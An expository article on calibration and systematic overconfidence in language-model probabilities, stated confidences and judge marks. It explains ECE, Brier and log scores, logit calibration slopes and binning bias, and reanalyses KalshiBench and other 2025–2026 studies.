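# Calibration and systematic over-prediction in language-model outputs

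## What does it mean for a language model's number to be too high?

A language model is a program that writes one piece of text at a time, computing probabilities for the possible next pieces and choosing among them. People now also use these models to produce numbers, such as the chance that an answer is right, the chance that an event will happen, or the mark that an essay deserves. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a thousand statements, about 700 of them turn out to be true.

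Language models often give probabilities that are too high by this standard. In August 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probabilities averaged 61.7% for the 87 problems that remained after an audit, and that the model solved nine of them, or 10.3%.

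Such errors harm whoever relies on the number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point to law and medicine, where models present invented court decisions and wrong drug dosages in a fully confident tone, giving readers no cue to check them. A developer who uses a third model's scores to choose between two models can also end up with the worse one if the third model overrates it.

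### Token probabilities, stated confidence and marks

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a *token probability* for every token that could come next, whether or not anyone asks how confident it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses these probabilities to measure confidence. It gives models a multiple-choice question, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer and is checked against the answer key. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4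 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

A model's token score for an answer depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The score after the bare question was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the score after the original prompt was above it in all 20. The same answer from the same model can therefore look underconfident or overconfident, so a claim that token probabilities are "too high" is incomplete without a description of how they were measured.

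In some cases the prompt itself fixes the right probability. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, describe a blind draw from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The chance of red is 99 in 197, or just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave the word "red" a probability of 99.7%. Lovering and colleagues call a model "calibrated" when its probabilities match the odds that the prompt implies. This is narrower than the usual sense, which concerns how often a model is right across many questions. A model could be well calibrated in the usual sense and still get the marbles wrong.

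Most people see a model's text but never its token probabilities. When asked, a model can write a *stated confidence* in that text, either as a number or as a phrase. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested both, using a survey of 123 people to convert phrases such as "almost certain" into numbers. Stated confidence is again compared with whether the answer is correct, but the correctness of a free-form answer has to be judged. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to check whether each answer meant the same as the reference. In a hybrid method, one asks the model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the token probability of the word "True".

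A probability for an event in the world is written the same way but judged by whether the event happens. According to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), earlier studies typically took the forecast straight from the model's text, so "I estimate a 20% chance" became 0.2. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A single outcome cannot refute a 20% forecast, so one has to collect many forecasts of about 20% and count how many of the events occurred. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) applies this test to football, checking for instance whether results forecast at 60% happen about 60% of the time, and finds no consistent bias in either direction. This is a counterexample to any claim that language models always over-predict, though a qualified one, because the test first averaged the forecasts of seven model versions, which lets their separate errors cancel.

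The last kind of number is the *mark*. A language model that marks or compares outputs in place of a person is called a judge, and its output may be a score out of 1,000, a rating from 1 to 5, or a pass or fail. A mark is too high if it is above what people would have given. Judges can also mark too low. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven were harsher than the human markers, the harshest by an average of 189 points, and the other averaged 30 points above the human marks. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants and from a language model. Its judge rated the model's feedback higher than human raters did and the assistants' feedback lower.

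Human marks are a less definite standard than an answer key or a football result, since two people can disagree about an essay without either being wrong. But their disagreement is too small to explain the judges' errors. On four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the average marks of two trained raters differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the highest and lowest judges' averages was 15 to 33% of the scale.

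### Calibration, over-prediction and overconfidence

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with probability *p* come true. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right, even though its probabilities don't help identify the wrong answers. The probabilities in the geometric-analysis study were far too high, but a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher one than a randomly chosen unsolved problem about 71% of the time, so they were still of some use for deciding which problem to try first.

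*Over-prediction* means that predictions are on average higher than the outcomes or human ratings they stand for. The measure is the signed gap:

signed gap = average prediction − average outcome

For the geometry problems, the signed gap is 61.7 − 10.3 = +51.4 percentage points. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but there were nine. For marks, the human mark replaces the outcome in the subtraction, which gives Sunkavalli's judges signed gaps from +30 to −189.

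Medicine has a longer record of this error and its effects. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. They ranked patients almost equally well, but Framingham over-predicted. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

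*Overconfidence* is confidence in one's own answers that exceeds the share of them that are right. It sounds like the same thing as over-prediction, and in the geometry study the two coincide, because the event that the model was predicting was its own success. In general they come apart. Consider a forecaster who says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time, with a hundred of each:

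| Forecast | Events | Number that happen | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | +20 points |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | −20 points |
| Average 50% | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The forecaster expects 100 events and 100 happen, so there is no over-prediction on average. But the forecasts are too extreme. They are too high for the likely events and too low for the unlikely ones, and these errors cancel in the signed gap. A measure that ignores the sign of each gap, such as the expected calibration error, comes to 20 points.

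Each forecast can be treated as an answer, "yes" where the forecaster says 90% and "no" where the forecaster says 10%. Every answer then has 90% confidence, but 140 of the 200 are right, which is 70%. The forecaster is therefore overconfident by 20 points, even though the average over-prediction is zero. A forecaster can also over-predict while being underconfident. Someone who says 40% for events that happen 20% of the time over-predicts by 20 points, but has in effect answered "no" with 60% confidence and is right 80% of the time.

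Terms vary between fields. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, for example, uses "overprediction" only for risks that are too high on average and associates "overconfident" with risks that are too extreme. The average also depends on which probabilities are included. GPT-4o's 99.7% for a red marble is nearly 50 points too high, but its probability for blue is too low by the same amount, so the signed gap averaged over both colours is zero. It would be zero for any split, because the two probabilities add up to one and exactly one colour comes out.

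Anyone who saw only the 90% forecasts in the table would mistake the forecaster's extremeness for systematic over-prediction. The list of geometry problems is selective in the same way, because it left out every problem to which the model gave less than 50%. Extremeness could therefore explain some of the 51-point gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the model solved only two of the 42 problems with probabilities between 50 and 59%, and forecasts that close to an even chance are hardly extreme.

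Marks can also have the opposite fault and bunch too closely together. Sunkavalli's judges averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Part of that contrast is an artefact of sorting essays by an imperfect human mark, which puts some essays in the bottom group because they were marked too low by chance. A check with two independent human raters showed bunching on two of the four English essay sets, none on another and the reverse on the last.

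### The logit

Percentages are an awkward scale for describing these errors, because they stop at 0 and 100. A correction that subtracts 20 points from every forecast would turn 10% into −10%. Statisticians get round this with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the logit, is about 0.85. An even chance has a logit of zero, lower probabilities have negative logits, and logits have no upper or lower limit.

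| Probability | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

The logit scale stretches the ends of the probability range, where small differences in percentage points are large differences in odds. Going from 50 to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 98 to 99% roughly doubles them. The scale also makes the too-extreme forecaster's error simple to correct. The forecasts have logits of 2.20 and −2.20 where 0.85 and −0.85 would have been right, so multiplying every logit by 0.39 corrects both halves of the table. If a forecaster's logits were all too high by the same amount, the correction would be to subtract that amount.

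### Maximum likelihood

The factor of 0.39 was easy to find because the example supplied the true frequencies. In practice one has only a limited set of outcomes and must estimate the correction from them, and the standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. Myung (2003), in *Tutorial on maximum likelihood estimation*, who traces the principle to the statistician R. A. Fisher in the 1920s, explains it with ten trials and seven successes. Take a coin that lands heads 7 times in 10, and let *w* be its unknown probability of heads. Ten tosses can contain seven heads in 120 different orders, so the probability of the result is

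L(*w*) = 120 × *w*⁷ × (1 − *w*)³

With the data held fixed, this is a function of *w* called the likelihood. It is 0.117 for a fair coin (*w* = 0.5), 0.215 at 0.6, 0.267 at 0.7, 0.201 at 0.8 and 0.057 at 0.9. To find the peak exactly, we can take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the peak in the same place. Apart from a constant, the logarithm is 7 log *w* + 3 log(1 − *w*). Its slope, 7/*w* − 3/(1 − *w*), is zero when 7(1 − *w*) = 3*w*, which gives *w* = 0.7. The second derivative there is −47.6, and a negative value confirms that this is a peak.

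The estimate equals the observed frequency. With several parameters there is often no such formula, so a computer searches for the peak in small steps.

The same arithmetic applies to a model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten independent answers and seven are right. The likelihood of that result is 0.057 if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, and 0.267, almost five times as high, if the chance is 70%. Ten answers are still weak evidence, because even a 50% chance gives a likelihood of 0.117, a little under half the figure for 70%.

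### Base models and post-training

Language models are also first trained by maximum likelihood. In pre-training, a developer adjusts the model's internal parameters to make a vast collection of existing text as probable as possible under the model. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. The coin example suggests why its probabilities might be well calibrated. If a passage continues in one way seven times out of ten, the likelihood is highest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.7.

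*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Anthropic describes this sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with pre-training on large and diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training. Post-training changes the aim from matching the frequencies in a body of text to producing responses that people prefer or that earn high rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. In all six pairs, the post-trained version answered more questions correctly but was worse calibrated.

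## How is calibration measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions. It puts 90% confidence on 50 answers, 35 of which are right, and 60% confidence on the other 50, 25 of which are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | +20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | +10 points |
| Average 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% | +15 points |

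These few numbers are enough to calculate all the common measures of calibration, and the measures don't all lead to the same conclusion about how good the model is.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of answers that were right against the model's confidence in them. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points in the example, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), lie below it, so the model is overconfident at both. Real confidences take many values, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 50 to 60% and 60 to 70%, and plot one point for each bin. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, regard these plots as the key tool for assessing calibration. The plots can show that a model's estimates are too high in one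 range and too low in another, which a single summary number hides.

The most common summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring sign, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the example, it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. The signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, is also 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The two measures agree because confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins.

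Suppose that 40 of the 60% answers had been right instead of 25. The gaps would be +20 and −20 points and would cancel, as they did for the too-extreme forecaster, so the signed gap would be zero while the ECE would be 0.20. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap and can be much larger, so a large ECE is not evidence of over-prediction.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report both numbers for this reason. In one of their tests, LifeEval, a model guesses how old a person will be when they die and states its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had fairly similar ECEs, 0.063 and 0.085. But Claude's average confidence was about 4 points below its success rate, while GPT-4o's was about 5 points above.

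*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) introduced a "net calibration error" to measure the direction of miscalibration. If the gaps in the ECE formula keep their signs, their weighted sum equals the overall signed gap between average confidence and accuracy, regardless of where the bin boundaries fall. The signed gap is therefore less sensitive to binning than the ECE, but it describes miscalibration less completely.

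### Proper scoring rules

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In the example, a right answer at 90% confidence costs 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.9² = 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is

35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 25 × 0.16 + 25 × 0.36 = 25.5

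and dividing by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.255.

A forecaster cannot improve its expected Brier score by reporting anything other than the true probability. Let *q* be the true probability that an answer is right and *p* the probability that the forecaster reports. The cost is (1 − *p*)² if the answer is right and *p*² if it is wrong, so

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

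= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the true one, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. It is therefore lowest only when the two probabilities are equal. For answers that are right 70% of the time, a report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21 and a report of 90% has one of 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score.

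Many plausible scoring rules do not give the best expected score to an honest probability. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while reporting 100% gives only 0.30. Training or selecting models by this rule would therefore reward overconfidence.

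The *log score*, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the answers. A right answer at 90% scores 0.105 and a wrong one scores 2.303, and the average for the example is 0.739. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the log-likelihood of the outcomes, so fitting a model of probabilities by maximum likelihood finds the parameters with the best log score.

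The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. Moving from 99% to 100% confidence in a wrong answer raises the Brier penalty from 0.98 to 1, but raises the log penalty from 4.6 to infinity. A single mistake at 100% therefore makes a model's average log score infinite. Language models sometimes state exactly 100% confidence, and Michael and colleagues put those answers in a separate bin.

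### What a Brier score contains

A score of 0.255 means little by itself. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The *calibration error* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.025. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 60%. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010. It is subtracted because a forecaster who separates likely successes from unlikely ones deserves a better score. *Uncertainty* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240 and depends only on the share of answers that were right. Together they give 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255.

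*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts by comparing three sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the model issued them: 90% and 60% | 0.255 |
| Recalibrated to the observed frequencies: 70% and 50% | 0.230 |
| The base rate every time: 60% | 0.240 |

The calibration error is how much recalibration would lower the model's score, 0.255 − 0.230 = 0.025. The resolution is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate, 0.240 − 0.230 = 0.010.

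The model's uncorrected confidences therefore score worse than a constant confidence of 60%. Forecasters often express this comparison as a *skill score*, one minus the ratio of the two Brier scores, which here is 1 − 0.255/0.240 = −0.06. The confidences contain some information about which answers are right, but overconfidence raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it. Correcting the overconfidence makes the skill score positive.

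The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests. A constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.09 on events that happen one time in ten, even though the skill is the same. Gneiting and Raftery therefore urge care in comparing scores from different sets of forecasts.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often summarise miscalibration with a line on the logit scale instead of bins:

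logit(probability of being right) = *a* + *b* × logit(confidence)

They fit the line to the individual outcomes by maximum likelihood. For a calibrated model, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

The *calibration intercept* is the value of *a* when the statistician fixes *b* at 1, and it measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. In the example it is −0.81, which divides all the odds by 2.25. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 4 to 1 (80%), and odds of 3 to 2 (60%) become 2 to 3 (40%). The average prediction is now 60%, which matches the observed average, but the two predictions are still wrong because the observed frequencies were 70% and 50%.

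That remaining error is in the spread of the probabilities, which the *calibration slope* measures. The slope is the value of *b* when both parameters are free. The model's confidences have logits of 2.20 and 0.41, a difference of 1.79. The observed frequencies have logits of 0.85 and 0, a difference of 0.85. The slope is therefore 0.85/1.79, or about 0.47. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too spread out.

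The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues gives a medical example of the opposite error. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an intercept of +0.81 and a slope of 0.93 among 894 women. Its probabilities had about the right spread but were too low overall, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. A heart-disease model in the same group's 2019 paper had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its probabilities were too high overall and too extreme.

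A straight line can miss a curved error, so an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee good calibration throughout the range. But a line can be fitted with less data than a curve. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and considered it defensible to use only the intercept and slope in smaller samples. The fitted line can also be used to correct future forecasts.

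### Calibration and telling right from wrong

To decide which answers to check, a user needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence than the right ones. The usual measure of this is the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The 71% in the geometric-analysis study is an AUC of 0.71.

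The 60 right and 40 wrong answers in the example form 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 875 of them (35 × 25) and the lower in 375 (25 × 15), and the other 1,150 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (875 + 575)/2,400, or 0.60. In the altered version, where the signed gap was zero, the AUC would be 0.43. Average confidence would match accuracy, but the model would tend to be more confident in its wrong answers.

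The AUC depends only on the ranking of the confidences. ADNEX, which estimates cancer risk, had an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change this. But a doctor who followed the new probabilities would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk of cancer.

The reverse case is a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Assigning 60% to each of the 100 answers would reduce the ECE to zero, but it would also reduce the AUC to 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack *sharpness*, meaning they don't concentrate on particular outcomes. They say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

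Very accurate models can come close to this degenerate case unnoticed. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 97% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons about a question, reports the AUC alongside the ECE and the Brier score because average calibration doesn't detect this kind of failure.

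### Bins and small samples

The ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If the bins are too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them. A single bin from 50 to 100% would give the altered example an ECE of zero instead of 0.20.

Narrow bins have a different problem, which is that chance makes them look miscalibrated. Take a perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers 70% confidence. As in the coin example, the probability of exactly seven successes is only 0.267, so in most samples there will be a gap, and the ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. The expected ECE of this perfect model depends on how many answers share a bin:

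| Answers per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, all answers at 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this upward bias is worse for better-calibrated models and smaller samples. Any method that uses bins and always gives a positive number will overestimate the error of a perfectly calibrated model, because the true error is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for a version of the ECE with squared gaps, where the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

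Binned estimates of calibration error can reverse comparisons between models when their bias differs from model to model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that this bias varies with a model's accuracy and increases with the number of bins. For the same networks, calibration could appear to improve or worsen with accuracy, depending on the bins.

Equal-width bins have another disadvantage, which is that modern models' confidences fall mostly in the top few. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a toy example with nine predictions, in which half the bins are empty when their number is raised from five to ten. Bins with equal numbers of answers have a lower bias. A method called ECE-sweep chooses the number of these bins automatically, adding more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation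 Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for language models. ECE-sweep reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* found that it chooses poorly for perfectly calibrated models, for which the best number of bins is four or fewer.

Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers, and all of GPT-4o's stated confidences in LifeEval were rounded. If many answers have a stated confidence of exactly 80% or 90%, the ECE can change depending on whether the researcher's bins include their lower or upper edge.

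The decomposition of the Brier score depends on the same choices. It was exact in the example because the model used only two confidence levels. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that when a bin contains different forecasts, the three parts add up to the Brier score obtained by replacing each forecast with its bin's average, which generally differs from the Brier score of the original forecasts. If every forecast is different and gets its own bin, the calibration error equals the whole Brier score, so the decomposition adds no information.

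Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use the data to determine the groups. Their method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher forecasts has the lower observed frequency. In the altered example, 80% of the 60% answers and 70% of the 90% answers were right, so the method would merge the two groups and assign 75% to both. The method produces a reproducible diagram and its own decomposition of the Brier score, but it assumes that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

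### KalshiBench

A mistake about what a number refers to can distort the ECE far more than the choice of bins. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test of yes-or-no questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. Five models answered 300 questions about events in October and November 2025. GPT-5.2-XHigh, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, had the worst ECE, at 0.395. Nel reports that only 33.7% of its answers were right when its confidence was between 90 and 100%, and calls this catastrophic.

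The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, then for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". It ended by instructing the model to be calibrated, so that when it was 70% confident it would be correct about 70% of the time. That instruction applies to a different quantity, the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose.

GPT-5.2-XHigh probably reported its confidence in its chosen answer, so that "no" with a confidence of 90% meant a 90% probability of "no". It answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes", it would have rated "yes" more likely on 299 of the 300 questions, of which only 121, or about 40%, resolved that way, yet 65.3% of its actual answers were right.

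Nel's calibration figures nevertheless treat the numbers as probabilities of "yes". Multiplying the "accuracy" in each bin by the number of answers in it and adding the products gives 121, which is the number of events that happened, whereas the model gave 196 correct answers. The 33.7% in the top bin is therefore the share of events that happened, 35 out of 104, and the model was presumably right to answer "no" to many of the others. Elsewhere the paper gives an error rate of 27.7% for answers with more than 90% confidence, which makes about 72% of them right. These are nearly the same answers as those in the top bin, so the two figures cannot both be their accuracy.

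All of the model's bins err in the same direction, so the ECE equals the difference between the average number, 79.8%, and the rate at which the events happened, 40.3%. That difference is 39.5 points. But if the numbers express confidence in the chosen answer, the model's average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy was 65.3%. (The average is slightly higher because a single 3% counts as 97% confidence in "no".) The overconfidence is then 14.8 points, well under half the published error.

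Nel also gives error rates for answers above 70% and 80% confidence. By subtraction one can estimate the accuracy in each range, though only roughly, because answers at exactly 80 or 90% may fall on either side of a boundary:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Published "accuracy" (events that happened) | Answers right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 92 | 62% | 46% | 55% |
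| 70–80% | 41 | 75% | 49% | 61% |
| 80–90% | 62 | 84% | 39% | 71% |
| 90–100% | 104 | 96% | 34% | 72% |

The estimates show accuracy rising with confidence, from about 55% to 72%, although in the published column the model seems to do worst when it is most confident. The remaining overconfidence is concentrated in answers where the model was nearly certain. These had an average confidence of 96% but were right little more often than those with 84%, so the model was overconfident by about 24 points.

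The Brier score also changes. The published figure is 0.433, but the estimates in the table imply about 0.25. A constant forecast of 40% would have scored 0.24, so GPT-5.2-XHigh did no better than the base rate by this measure, but not much worse either.

The other models followed the prompt to varying degrees:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy |
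|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have mostly given probabilities of "yes", so its ECE is the only one of the five that comes close to measuring what it should. Even that figure is partly noise. With about 30 answers in each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of forecasts would have an expected ECE of about 0.06, half of what Nel found.

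*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a different study of Kalshi questions, also suggests that the published errors are too large. It reports an ECE of 0.097 for the event probabilities that Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-235B, gave on 3,208 questions. The comparison is loose because that study excluded sports, weather and cryptocurrency.

The general finding of overconfidence still holds. With 300 questions, chance alone could move a model's accuracy by about 5 points in either direction. Four of the models have gaps larger than that, while Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2-XHigh is no longer an extreme case, which removes much of Nel's evidence that extended reasoning harms calibration. That evidence was already weak, because the test did not include the same model with less reasoning.

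## How far do current models over-predict?

Once its scoring error is corrected, KalshiBench shows five models overconfident by between 4.5 and 16 points. Studies with more models and question types find average gaps of about the same size, but individual results vary widely. GPT-4o, for example, was about 50 points overconfident on a set of logic puzzles and 14 points underconfident on a reading test.

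### Confidence in answers

Both of GPT-4o's figures come from the study of 11 models that Michael and colleagues published in May 2026. They took models from 2024 and 2025, gave them six sets of questions and registered their plan of analysis in advance. Overall, the models' average confidence in their favoured answer was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points. Averaging the 11 models' results separately for each set gives a more varied picture:

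| Question set | Average accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10 points |
| LifeEval (guessing ages at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
| Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
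| Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |

For the second set, Michael and colleagues took answers from an existing collection in which about half are deliberately false, and told each model that the answers were its own.

The overall gap of 9 points depends on this mix of questions. True-or-false trivia makes up about 40% of the questions and logic puzzles only about 1%, so a collection with more puzzles would probably have produced a larger gap. Some underconfidence is also hard to avoid on the easy sets, because at 96% accuracy a model's confidence can be at most 4 points too high but much more than 4 points too low.

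The logic puzzles help separate difficulty from subject matter, because the same puzzles were easy for four models and hard for the other seven. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models averaged 96% accuracy with 94% confidence. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy with 78% confidence. Their accuracy was 59 points lower than the first group's, but their confidence was only 16 points lower.

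o3 was the one exception to the general overconfidence. Its confidence was no more than 2 points above its accuracy on any of the six sets, and on three of them it was 15 to 22 points below.

### LifeEval

The question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. They tell the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and set the margin for its guess at 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A narrower margin makes the question harder.

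Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the actual probability that each guess falls within the margin and the highest probability that any guess could achieve. That highest probability averages 56.8% over the questions, and the models' guesses averaged 53.4%. Most guesses were therefore nearly as good as possible, and the models differed mainly in how confident they were.

The models were about 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year. Their average confidence was 34.2%, and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, which had a margin of 20 years, they were about 11 points underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%.

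Michael and colleagues also compared five "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average actual probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
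| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

Difficulty in the last row means 100% minus the best achievable probability. If a model's confidence did not vary with difficulty, each additional 10 points of difficulty would lower the model's success rate by about 10 points, so the figure would be about 10. Claude Haiku 3's figure was 9.96. Its confidence averaged about 80% and was almost the same whether the margin was one year or twenty.

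The comparison doesn't establish that reasoning itself improves calibration, because the two groups differ in other ways. Some of the reasoning models seem to have memorised the life tables. Another language model checked the answers and found clear use of specific table values in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had a low ECE, at 0.040, and only one of its 751 answers showed such use.

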